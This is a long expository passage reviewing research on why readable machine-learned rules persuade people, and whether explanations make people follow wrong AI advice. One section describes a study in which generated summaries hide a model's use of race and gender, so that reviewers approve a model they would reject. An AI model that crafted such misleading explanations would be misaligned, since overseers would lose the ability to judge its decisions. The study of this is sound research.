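A long rule can be convincing because it describes a thing more fully. The rule "if it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to tell elephants from other animals, but adding tusks, big ears and thick grey skin gives a better picture of an elephant. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short. The experts preferred explanations that showed the weight of every piece of evidence for and against a diagnosis.

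The reader's knowledge may matter too. In a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students considered larger models easier to understand when the data concerned labour, a subject they were expected to know. They preferred smaller models for data about contact lenses, which they were not expected to know.

### Misreading "and"

A simpler explanation is that some people misread the rules. "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means he invited both groups, not just the people who belong to both. Someone who reads "and" this way in a rule will think each extra condition widens it. They would take "English-language films and films released in 2010" to cover every English-language film plus every film from 2010, when the rule covers only English-language films released in 2010.

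To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues gave a new group the same pairs but added questions to the entry quiz. Each added question paired a rule containing two conditions that could not both be true with another rule, which participants had to prefer. The share who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for the city rules and from 13% to 44% for the mushroom rules.

Among participants who passed the harder quiz, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened for mushrooms. Misreading "and" may therefore explain the result for cities but not all of the result for mushrooms. However, the harder quiz also removed careless participants, which may account for part of the change.

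### Accuracy on display, and the number of cases behind it

In the third experiment, participants compared film rules and also saw how often each rule had been right and how many films it covered. One rule, that English-language films get bad ratings, was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. A longer rule, that English-language films from 2010 get bad ratings, was right for 29 of 55 films, or 53%.

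The long rule looks slightly better, but its percentage is very uncertain because it is based on so few films. The 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the short rule and 13 for the long rule, so the data give no reason to think the long rule is more accurate.

The correlation between a rule's accuracy and people's preference for it was zero when they could not see the figures and 0.24 when they could. The number of films a rule covered had no significant effect in either case. This is also a problem for the explanation based on "and". If people like long rules because they think they cover more cases, we would expect them to care about coverage when they can see it.

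It is reasonable to prefer the more accurate rule, but the displayed accuracy came from the data that produced the rules, so it does not show how well a rule will work elsewhere. In the invented example of the two hospitals, the red sticker rule would appear with 95% accuracy in hospital A and the sound rule with 90%, which would make the wrong rule more convincing.

### One relevant condition may be enough

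The fourth experiment examined the content of rules by asking new participants to rate how relevant individual conditions seemed, such as whether an Academy Award nomination points to a good film. Fürnkranz and colleagues then compared these ratings with the earlier preferences. For rules about cities, plausibility had a correlation of 0.31 with the rating of a rule's most relevant condition and 0.29 with the average rating of its conditions.

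For mushrooms, participants rated the relevance of general properties such as the shape of the cap. The correlation was 0.27 for the most relevant property in a rule and −0.11 for the average, so one property that seemed important could make a rule more convincing even if the rest did not seem important. Longer rules have more chances to include such a property, which could explain part of their appeal. There was no effect for traffic deaths, perhaps because most of the conditions were groups of countries, which don't suggest any cause.

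The fifth experiment tested whether people prefer rules about familiar things. The researchers used PageRank, which measures how central an article is in Wikipedia's network of links, as a stand-in for familiarity. PageRank did not correlate significantly with plausibility for cities, films or traffic. But it may be a poor measure of what participants recognised, so the question remains open.

People also seem to prefer rules whose conditions belong together. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an earlier study in which readers tended to trust a rule more when its conditions came from one topic. They would accept a rule that a city has a high quality of living if it is a European capital of culture and home to many book publishers. They found the rule less plausible if it paired capital of culture status with the number of airlines founded there.

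A program given data on unemployment in French departments produced rules about latitude and longitude, rules about population and area, and rules that mixed the two kinds of figure. All of them divided the departments in a similar way, into mainland and overseas. A reader could mistake the rule about population and area for an economic explanation, when in these data it mainly identifies the overseas departments.

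When a dataset has many columns, a program can often choose between several rules that fit the data equally well. In 2014, Gabriel and colleagues modified a rule learner to prefer rules whose conditions had related meanings, and its accuracy did not fall significantly. Designers can therefore make rules more convincing without making them more accurate.

### Experts reject rules that run the wrong way

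Participants in the online experiments knew little about the topics. Experts have firmer expectations, especially about whether a factor makes an outcome more or less likely. For example, a neurologist expects a patient who makes more mistakes on a memory test to be more likely to have dementia.

In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) found that learned rules often contradicted what people would expect. Their program learned to screen patients for early dementia from age, sex, education and answers to two standard tests. One of its rule lists began by classifying patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street. On average, a list contained 4.65 conditions, and 2.13 of them treated a sign of dementia as evidence that the patient was normal, or the reverse.

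Pazzani and colleagues give two reasons why a wrong rule can seem right. First, a program chooses a rule's later conditions using only the few patients who satisfy the earlier ones, so chance patterns become more likely. Second, several conditions often fit the data about equally well, so the program may pick an odd one when a sensible one would have worked.

They changed the program to let a user declare the direction of each effect and to ignore any condition that contradicted it. Over 50 trials, accuracy on held-back patients averaged 90.7% with these constraints and 90.6% without them.

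Two neurologists then rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to follow each of 32 rule lists, 16 from each version of the program.

| | Lists without constraints | Lists with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| **Neurologist involved in the project** | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| **Independent neurologist** | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Both neurologists preferred the lists whose conditions pointed in the expected directions. The independent neurologist did not know the purpose of the study, which makes that result more persuasive, but was not very willing to follow either kind of list. For both, willingness to follow a list was more closely linked to how many of its conditions pointed the wrong way than to its length. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), a later study by the same three researchers, found the same preference among experts for rules from two medical datasets,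 on dementia and the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate as the others.

Checking whether each factor changes the risk in the expected direction would have stopped the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, but not the Wuhan COVID-19 tree, because all of its cut-offs ran the way a doctor would expect. A constraint on direction can also hide a fault in the data. If the pneumonia team had ruled out in advance that asthma could lower the risk of death, their program would have produced a more acceptable model from the same records. Any distortion from treatment would have remained in those records and could have affected the parts of the model about other illnesses, but the odd rule that alerted people to it would have been missing.

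### Twenty biases, few of them tested on rules

Psychologists have documented many other ways people misjudge evidence. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, selected twenty of these biases and worked out how each might affect someone reading learned rules. Apart from the experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues, their evidence comes from general psychology, and they found no study of these biases that focused on machine learning. The table groups the twenty by their likely effect.

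| Likely effect on a reader | Biases | Tests on learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Prefers longer or more specific rules** | Representativeness, disjunction fallacy, information bias, confusion of a rule with its reverse, misreading "and" | "And" tested: it may explain the preference for long rules about cities, but not all of it for mushrooms |
| **Misjudges what each condition adds** | Averaging, unit bias, weak evidence effect | None directly |
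| **Trusts high accuracy on few cases** | Base-rate neglect, insensitivity to sample size, overconfidence | Sample size tested: people ignored it for films |
| **Prefers what is familiar or easy to recall** | Availability, reiteration, mere exposure, recognition, ambiguity aversion | Recognition tested with PageRank: no significant effect |
| **Gives in to earlier beliefs or to presentation** | Confirmation bias, primacy, contrast with other options, negativity bias | None |

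In a well-known 1983 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The usual explanation is *representativeness*: people judge how well a description matches their picture of Linda instead of how probable it is. A detailed rule might seem right in the same way, although results from general psychology do not always carry over to rules.

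But adding a condition to a rule differs from adding a detail to a description, which can never make the description more probable. If $B$ stands for being a bank teller and $F$ for being a feminist, then $\Pr(B \text{ and } F)$ can't exceed $\Pr(B)$. A condition narrows the cases a rule applies to, and the rule may well be right more often for the cases that remain. If the rule predicts $C$ when $A$ is true, adding a condition $D$ changes its accuracy from $\Pr(C \mid A)$ to $\Pr(C \mid A, D)$, which can be higher or lower. So a reader who prefers the longer of two rules isn't necessarily committing Linda's fallacy. Kliegr and colleagues note that longer rules tend to be more accurate on the data they cover, though they often cover fewer cases.

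One of their proposed remedies is to show counts, such as "80 of 100 films", because people make fewer mistakes with counts than with percentages in other tasks. This remedy also has less support than it might seem, because participants in the experiment with film rules saw both counts and percentages, and the number of films still made no difference to their preferences.

Repetition may matter more for rule sets than for single rules. In experiments by Hasher and colleagues, people rated how true general statements seemed over several sessions. The average rating rose for repeated statements, whether they were true or false, but not for statements that appeared only once. Programs often produce many overlapping rules, so a reader may see the same claim ten times in slightly different forms. If repetition has the same effect here, the tenth version will seem more believable than the first,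 even though all ten come from the same cases.

The usual explanation for this effect is *fluency*, or how easily people process information. A repeated statement is easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign that the statement is true. Philosophers have asked whether the same thing happens on a larger scale, when someone finally understands how something works.

### Trout on the sense of understanding

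Readers can usually follow a short rule at once, and following it feels much like learning something about the world. The philosopher J. D. Trout calls this feeling the *sense of understanding*. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) and later work, Trout argues that scientists should largely ignore this feeling when judging an explanation.

Trout's argument begins with the claim that people can feel they understand something when they don't. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that people always know when they understand, and Stephen Grimm has defended Trout against her. Both sides may be partly right about learned rules. Someone who can apply the rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days knows that they understand the rule, but that doesn't mean they understand the weather.

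Trout then argues that the feeling comes partly from biases unrelated to truth, such as overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that one could have predicted it. A doctor who learns that a rule links high LDH to death may feel that this was obvious all along. But these biases don't show how often the feeling is wrong. Eyesight is subject to illusions too, and people are right to rely on it most of the time.

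Finally, Trout argues that science has a better sign of a good explanation, which is that it makes accurate predictions. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, replies that this standard suits research communities that can spend generations on a question. People making everyday decisions have little time and can't test everything they rely on. For example, a doctor in the middle of a shift can't run a trial before deciding whether to follow a rule.

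Trout's standard has another difficulty, because a readable but wrong rule also predicts accurately on new cases from the same source as its training data. Prediction is a better test than a feeling, but only if the predictions are about the kind of cases people will use the rule for.

### Nguyen on the seductions of clarity

Nguyen is less critical of people who rely on the feeling and more worried about what can exploit it. People have limited time and attention, Nguyen argues, so they need some signal that they have thought about a question enough. They could instead set a standard in advance and stop once they meet it, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. Nguyen accepts that this sometimes works but thinks many questions are too open-ended for it. A hospital about to adopt a rule has less of an excuse for relying on the feeling, because it can decide beforehand how many local outcomes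 it wants to see.

Nguyen next proposes that people often treat a sense of clarity as the signal to stop investigating, and keep going while they feel confused. The evidence is research on fluency, which shows that people more readily believe statements that are familiar or printed in a legible font. Nguyen anticipates the objection that a font is unlikely to make anyone end an important inquiry. The reply is that understanding brings a richer feeling than legibility does, in which scattered facts fit together and a person can suddenly explain new cases with ease.

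This answer makes the proposal more believable, but the experiments support it less directly because they mostly concern simple ease. Nguyen presents the proposal as a hypothesis that would explain several observations at once, and calls for more empirical work. A direct test would measure whether people check a clear rule less than an unclear one of the same quality.

The argument also works only if clarity can come from something other than understanding. Nguyen's first example is conspiracy theories, which let their followers quickly explain almost any event, and even evidence against the theory. Someone who designs such a theory can concentrate on making it satisfying because it doesn't have to be right.

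Nguyen's second example involves no deception, so it is a closer match than conspiracy theories for a program that learns rules, which has no intent to deceive. At a university where Nguyen taught, departments had to enter test scores as evidence that students were achieving official "learning outcomes". The scores for one class fed into the department's results, and then into claims about the whole university's core values. The system made it easy to produce justifications that everyone in the institution could understand and use, but it was much less clear that the scores reflected a good education.

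Point tables and short rule lists are easy to use and explain, which is one of the reasons for using readable models. A loan officer with a three-line rule can classify any applicant in seconds and explain every decision to a manager. But a rule that wrongly predicts which borrowers will repay is just as easy to use and explain, because that ease depends only on the rule's form.

Nguyen concludes that people may stop investigating before they discover the flaws. Clear wording is evidently not enough to cause this, since the asthma rule was as clear as a rule can be and the pneumonia team still investigated it because it conflicted with what they knew. Nguyen's notion of clarity can explain this case because it also covers how well a rule fits with other knowledge, and the asthma rule did not fit, at least until the doctors found a reason for it. On this reading, the danger is greatest for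 rules that are both easy to understand and in line with the reader's expectations.

As a defence, Nguyen recommends learning to be suspicious of ideas that seem a little too clear, much as people have learned to distrust snacks that taste a little too good. This suspicion could usefully prompt people to check a rule again. But if they applied it to every readable model, they would distrust good rules as much as bad ones, because both are clear.

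### Explaining a rule can strengthen belief in it

People usually find an explanation for a surprising pattern, and the doctors in the pneumonia project offered one for the asthma rule. Psychologists have studied what happens to a belief once someone has explained it.

In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave students two case histories, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one. Some students read that the successful firefighter liked taking risks and the other was cautious, while the rest read the reverse. The experimenters asked some students to write down why risk-taking might be linked to success or failure. They then told students that the cases were fictitious.

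Some students read two cases suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, and others read two suggesting the opposite. Both groups tended to keep believing what they had read even after learning that the cases were fictitious and therefore no evidence. Even two real cases would have been very little evidence. The tendency to keep the belief was stronger among students who had written an explanation.

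This persistence isn't entirely unreasonable. A student who wrote that firefighters have to act quickly in danger had thought of a reason that did not depend on the two cases, so the reason remained after the cases were gone. But students in the other group could just as easily write that careless firefighters get people killed. Being able to explain a pattern is weak evidence for it if the opposite pattern is equally easy to explain. Similarly, a reader who thinks of a mechanism for a learned rule gains a reason to believe it that does not depend on the original evidence.

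Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) covers many experiments in which people became more confident that something was true, or would happen, after explaining or imagining it. Koehler argues that people have to treat a hypothesis as true temporarily to explain it, and that while they do, they interpret the evidence on that assumption and pay less attention to alternatives. Asking people to explain a different outcome can reduce the effect.

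A puzzle by Peter Wason, which Kliegr and colleagues describe, shows how people can keep believing a wrong rule while testing it. Participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule, and they can propose other sequences and ask whether they follow it too. The rule is that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects that they go up by two might try 3, 5, 7 and then 10, 12, 14, and get a "yes" each time. Only a sequence that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1, 2, 10, would reveal the mistake. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed that testing cases one expects to fit can be a very good strategy under realistic conditions, but it fails here because the suspected rule is narrower than the true one.

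In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested whether explaining can make people worse at learning when a pattern has exceptions. In two experiments, one about vehicles and one about people, participants learned to sort examples into categories. Some had to explain why each example belonged to its category, and others studied the examples without explaining. When a general pattern fit most but not all of the examples, explaining made learning harder. Participants who explained looked for broad patterns and applied them too widely, when they would have done better to learn the exceptions.

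The researchers regard this as a side effect of looking for broad patterns, which is useful when there is a reliable one to find. None of these experiments on explaining used rules learned by a program, so they don't show how large the effect would be for someone reading such a rule. They do suggest that asking reviewers to explain why a rule makes sense could make them more confident in it without giving them any new evidence.

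### When a sense of understanding is a good sign

Trusting the feeling is sometimes reasonable. People usually find things easy to think about because they have experience with them, and experience often brings accuracy. Nguyen cites a 2010 analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, which concluded that this ease, called fluency, is a good guide to truth when a person's surroundings contain more true statements than false ones. The larger the share of true statements, the more reliable fluency is.

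Choosing the option one recognises can also work well. In an experiment by Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer, people had to say which of two cities was larger. When they recognised only one of the two, the typical participant chose it 93% of the time. This is reasonable because newspapers mention large cities more often. It fails when the smaller city is better known. For example, many Western readers have heard of Hong Kong but not of Chongqing, which has several times as many inhabitants.

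Expert judgments about direction also contain real information. Pazzani and colleagues reversed all their constraints, so that the program had to treat dementia, for instance, as less likely with age. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 88.1%, a small but statistically significant drop. The neurologists' expectations matched the data, although a list that contradicted all of them could still look accurate.

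Probability theory shows what the feeling is worth. Suppose a share $r$ of the rules that someone reads are right where they will be used. Let $s_R$ be the share of right rules that make sense to this reader, and $s_W$ the share of wrong rules that do. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a rule is right, given that it makes sense, is

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{makes sense}) = \frac{r\, s_R}{r\, s_R + (1-r)\, s_W}$$

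The table uses invented numbers. In both cases, 90% of right rules make sense to the reader. In the middle column, 30% of wrong rules also make sense, and in the last column, 90% do.

| Share of all rules that are right | Chance that a sensible rule is right, if 30% of wrong rules make sense | The same chance, if 90% of wrong rules make sense |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
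| 20% | 43% | 20% |

The feeling that a rule makes sense is useful evidence that it is right if wrong rules usually seem odd, though it can't make up for a source that produces mostly wrong rules. If wrong rules make sense as often as right ones, the feeling is no evidence at all, and the reader might as well judge a rule's chance of being right from the overall share of right rules.

A program that discards odd rules before anyone sees them can push a reader from the middle column towards the last, unless it removes wrong rules more often than right ones. Training a language model on human approval can have a similar effect. So can knowing too little about the subject for anything to seem odd.

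The feeling that a rule is right should be most reliable in readers who have seen many cases like those the rule will apply to and learned how they turned out. Nguyen points out that engineers soon find out if their theory of bridges is wrong, because the bridges fall down. People in other fields may never get such clear feedback. Lenders, for example, don't learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

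Even an experienced reader may have good grounds for accepting only part of a rule. Doctors know from experience that high LDH is a bad sign, so they were right to find that part of the Wuhan tree convincing. But they could not know from experience that 365 was the right cut-off for patients in another country, where labs might use a different test kit.

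## Whether readability makes people follow wrong advice

A reader can find a rule convincing and still overrule it when a particular case looks different. To test whether people follow advice, researchers give them a series of decisions with a system's recommendation for each, and make sure that some recommendations are wrong. Only some participants also see reasons for the recommendations. Very few of these experiments used a readable model. In most, the reasons were an explanation added to a neural network or a language model, so we should be careful about applying the results to rules.

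### Measuring reliance

Let $F_R$ be the share of right advice people follow, and $F_W$ the share of wrong advice they follow. Overreliance means following wrong advice, so $F_W$ measures it. The difference $F_R - F_W$ shows how well people tell right advice from wrong. It is 100 percentage points for someone who follows all the right advice and none of the wrong advice. It is zero for someone who follows all advice or decides by tossing a coin.

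If a decision has only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice gives the right one. When a share $a$ of the advice is right, people therefore decide correctly in this share of cases:

$$a F_R + (1-a)(1-F_W)$$

In the invented example below, an explanation makes people follow 10 points more of all the advice, right or wrong.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice followed** | 70% | 80% |
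| **Wrong advice followed** | 50% | 60% |
| **Difference** | 20 points | 20 points |
| **Correct decisions in 100, if 80 pieces of advice are right** | 66 | 72 |
| **Correct decisions in 100, if 30 pieces of advice are right** | 56 | 52 |

People are no better at telling right advice from wrong, but they make six more correct decisions where most of the advice is right. Someone who measured only accuracy there would conclude that the explanation had improved people's judgment. Where most of the advice is wrong, the same change in behaviour leads them to make four fewer correct decisions. A readable but wrong rule can produce both results, since it is usually right where it was learned and may usually be wrong elsewhere.

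These rates can't show whether the advice caused a mistake, because a person who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe a design that deals with this. Participants give a first answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. Researchers can then calculate how often people abandon a wrong answer for right advice, and how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice:

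$$\text{correct switching} = \frac{\text{cases with first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right}}{\text{cases with first answer wrong, advice right}}$$

$$\text{correct persistence} = \frac{\text{cases with first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right}}{\text{cases with first answer right, advice wrong}}$$

A drawback of this design is that asking people for an answer before they see the advice makes them commit to one, which doctors and loan officers who see the advice straight away don't have to do.

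### Insulin advice with a rule

In the experiment closest to the subject of learned rules, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (*Evaluating XAI*, 2021) asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine having it and to choose between a higher and a lower insulin dose than usual. A fictitious system advised them, using factors such as exercise, hours of sleep and the temperature. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw an if-then rule with the cut-off that had decided the advice. The third saw the advice with two past cases, one in which the same advice had proved right and one in which different advice had.

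The system used sensible factors with the wrong cut-offs, much as the Wuhan COVID-19 tree did in other hospitals. The correct dose was higher above 26 °C, but the system's cut-off was 31 °C. For exercise, the correct cut-off was 17 minutes and the system's was 20. Its advice was right two-thirds of the time. Participants practised on 18 cases, with feedback on each choice, and then decided 30 more.

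People who saw rules or past cases with the advice followed it more often than people who saw only the advice. The evidence is strong for past cases but borderline for rules (p = 0.049). If rules had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise about 5% of the time. The p-value for rules was calculated without one member of the rule group who followed only a third of the advice, and van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that this exclusion affected the results.

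The researchers conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. But they counted all the advice people followed, without separating right from wrong. If the additional advice people followed had all been right, accuracy should have risen as much as following did. Accuracy rose only slightly, and the rise could be due to chance. This suggests that people also followed more wrong advice, though groups of about 15 are too small to settle it.

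A companion experiment with 45 other people used a system that was always right and tested whether participants understood it. Those who had seen rules were better at naming the factor behind a piece of advice. They were no better than the others at predicting the system's advice in new situations, but they rated their own understanding higher. Across all participants, self-rated understanding did not correlate significantly with performance on either test. The rules gave people a stronger sense of understanding than their predictions justified, which is broadly consistent with Trout's argument.

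### Bail rules shown to law students

In the insulin experiment, people saw one rule at a time. Lakkaraju and Bastani (*How do I fool you?*, 2019) showed some of their participants an entire rule set. It predicted which defendants would flee or commit another crime if a judge released them on bail, and it was right for 83% of the defendants in the test data. It used race and gender, which all 47 participants, who were law students, had said such a model should leave out. It did not use the two features they most wanted, previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

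A program then wrote three summaries of the rule set, also as if-then rules. Each matched the original's output for 97% to 99% of test defendants. The researchers showed 41 of the students either the original rules or one summary and asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court record | Would deploy the model |
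|---|---|---|---|
| **The real rules** | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| **Summary 1** | No | No | 70% |
| **Summary 2** | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| **Summary 3** | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The summaries could hide race and gender because other features in the data carry much of the same information. In the extreme case, two features always match, so a rule that uses either one gives the same answers. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a summary can then agree with a model on every case without naming the feature that people object to.

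Nearly everyone who read the real rules rejected them, so reading the whole model protected these students from a model they considered unfair. But the third summary is also a short rule set that a court could adopt. It would treat about 98% of defendants the same way as the rejected rules, and most students would probably have approved of it. The reasons students gave for their answers confirm that they judged the model by the features they saw named.

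The experiment measured how willing people were to deploy a model, a single decision made before the model gives any advice. It also concerned unfairness, which readers can recognise from a single word in a rule, whereas no single word would show them that a cut-off for a blood test is wrong.

### Reasons attached to unreadable models

Larger experiments have measured whether people follow individual pieces of advice, but they used models that nobody can read. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose items on which a neural network was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions. Earlier experiments had mostly used models much more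 accurate than people, so anything that made people follow the model would have looked like a benefit.

Every group that received advice also saw the network's confidence score. Some groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. People who received advice with a confidence score were more accurate than people alone or the network alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate with the score alone and 88% accurate when they also saw highlighted words.

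That small change is the net result of opposite effects. Explaining the network's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right. When it was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions but raised accuracy by about 5% on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the network's mistakes on book reviews without help and learned to rely on it less. Participants could learn this because they found out after every item whether they had been right.

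A more recent experiment measured both rates of following. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying used cars to judge whether each of 16 asking prices was reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 advised them, and its advice was right for 75% of the cars. Half the participants also saw its written reasons.

| | Advice only | Advice with reasons |
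|---|---|---|
| **Right advice followed** | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| **Wrong advice followed** | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| **Difference** | 9.9 points | 12.3 points |

The rise for right advice is statistically significant, while the rise for wrong advice could easily be due to chance (p = 0.515). But the experiment had three times as many cases with right advice, so it measured that rate more precisely. When Mishra and colleagues compared the two rises directly, they found no significant difference, so the results don't show that reasons affected only right advice. Reasons made people follow somewhat more advice but did not clearly improve their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

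People still made slightly more correct decisions when the advice came with reasons, about 65% compared with 62% without them, as in the worked example where most of the advice is right. They would have reached 75% by following every piece of advice. Mishra and colleagues think the reasons did not help people find errors because they described how the model reached its answer without adding evidence about the car.

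The experiment also varied whether people saw, alongside the overall advice, separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 71% to 80%, and the share of wrong advice they followed from 62.5% to 75%. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. People could be falsely reassured in the same way when overlapping rules agree about a case.

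### Text and charts that change people's minds

If explanations persuade people, those who see one should drop their own answers more often. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed decisions by 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each person gave a first answer, saw a recommendation and then gave a final answer. Depending on the group, the recommendation came either with no explanation or with one that showed how much each fact about the student had counted, using highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or a text.

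When the advice contradicted their first answer, people switched to it 43% of the time. The odds of switching were 6.5 times higher with a text explanation than with no explanation, and 4.9 times higher with a chart. Multiplying the odds by 6.5 would raise a one-in-three chance of switching to about three in four. Highlights had no significant effect.

The figure for text is also an estimate for people with no experience of AI. For people with experience, the same statistical model implies odds only about 1.8 times higher. Their behaviour differed in another way:

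| People who saw text explanations | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **No experience of AI** | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| **Some experience of AI** | 51.1% | 36.9% |

People without experience who were given text switched to wrong advice almost as readily as to right advice, so the text changed their minds without helping them tell the two apart. Experienced people were better at this with text, but with charts they switched to wrong advice in 59% of the cases where they had been right. Across all groups, people switched to right advice 48% of the time and to wrong advice 34% of the time.

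These results are provisional, partly because Spillner and colleagues designed the study for other questions and explored the data afterwards. They also collected the text and chart groups in a second round, using advice from a different system. That system was as accurate as the first, but it may have made its mistakes on different students, which could account for some of the difference in switching. The ranges of error are also wide, from 2 to nearly 22 for text.

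In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the advice and its explanation. The researchers had hidden an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. The system agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Still, an explanation can apparently sway people who have only glanced at it, and when it does, its effect can't depend much on whether its content is sound.

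In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues had 85 doctors and medical students each judge 80 chest X-rays with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. Despite their training, participants relied too much on the advice when it came with a written explanation. They did so less when they also saw a heat map of the image regions that had influenced the AI.

Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. Factually correct explanations misled people into agreeing with wrong advice. In one case, the network wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly. Poor explanations could help clinicians spot a mistake. A readable but wrong rule often resembles the lung-bleeding case, because its conditions can be true of the patient and medically sensible while its conclusion is false.

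### Wrong reasons for right advice

A false reason might do harm even when the advice is right, if people remember the reason and use it later. To test this, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, taught 160 people to recognise three architectural styles, Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. After a short test, participants classified 12 buildings with one of four kinds of help, and then six more without help. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and was always right. One group received it with explanations that did not fit the named style, such as Art Deco features for an Art Nouveau building.

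| Help with the first 12 buildings | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| **Advice only** | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| **Advice with correct explanations** | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| **Advice with wrong explanations** | 86.0% | 63.3% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations damage people's ability to do the task alone, but their table supports a weaker conclusion. People who had seen wrong explanations did about as well afterwards as those who had seen only advice, and better than those who had received no help. They did worse than people who had seen correct explanations, but the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.085). The scores are at least as consistent with correct explanations teaching people something as with wrong ones doing damage.

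The participants' own descriptions of the styles give somewhat better evidence of false learning. A language model scored these descriptions for correctness. People who had seen wrong explanations averaged 55%, significantly below the 62% for those who had seen advice only. They also scored lower than people who had received no help (57%), though that difference could be chance.

Something similar could happen in a hospital that uses a rule that is usually right, but for the wrong reason. Junior doctors who use the rule daily may come to believe, for instance, that asthma protects pneumonia patients, and keep that belief when they move to a hospital that doesn't use the rule. The experiment lasted about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether such beliefs persist.

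### Studies that found little or no effect

Not every experiment finds that explanations increase reliance. In an experiment with 274 people, Casolin and colleagues compared advice alone with advice plus important features, similar examples or both. They found no evidence that any of these explanations improved reliance. People relied more on wrong advice when the explanations included examples, even though these explanations seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations produced a small, non-significant change in how well people's reliance matched the quality of the advice.

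Some results are more favourable to explanations. Casolin and colleagues describe an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to give up a wrong answer for right advice, but didn't significantly change how often they kept a right answer against wrong advice. In another experiment, by Humer and colleagues, examples helped people identify wrong advice about images, while explanations based on important features made no significant difference. However, Cabitza and colleagues re-examined four of their own earlier studies and found that advice with explanations led people towards wrong answers more than advice alone did.

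Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many experiments, in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further on average. This agrees with the results of Bansal and colleagues. However, it provides little evidence about overreliance, because performance depends both on how often people follow right advice and on how often they follow wrong advice. An average effect near zero could mean that explanations have no effect, or that gains from following right advice more often offset losses from following wrong advice more often.

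In the individual experiments, explanations sometimes raise both $F_R$ and $F_W$, sometimes change neither, and only occasionally lower $F_W$. A good theory should explain when each happens.

### The cost of checking

Many researchers have attributed overreliance to mental shortcuts triggered by the mere presence of an explanation. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people instead weigh effort against benefit when they choose whether to accept the advice, do the task alone, or check the advice, perhaps with the help of an explanation. Checking takes time and effort but improves the chance of a correct decision.

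A simplified version fits in one line. Let $p$ be the chance that the advice is wrong, as the person sees it, $v$ the value of avoiding a wrong decision, and $c$ the cost of a check that would reveal any error. Checking is worthwhile when

$$p \cdot v > c$$

Suppose a loan officer thinks that 5% of a system's recommendations are wrong, and that a wrong decision costs the bank $2,000. Checking a recommendation is then worth up to $100. If checking takes $150 of staff time, the officer will accept the advice unchecked. An explanation that points to the one document worth reading might cut the cost to $40, and then the officer will check.

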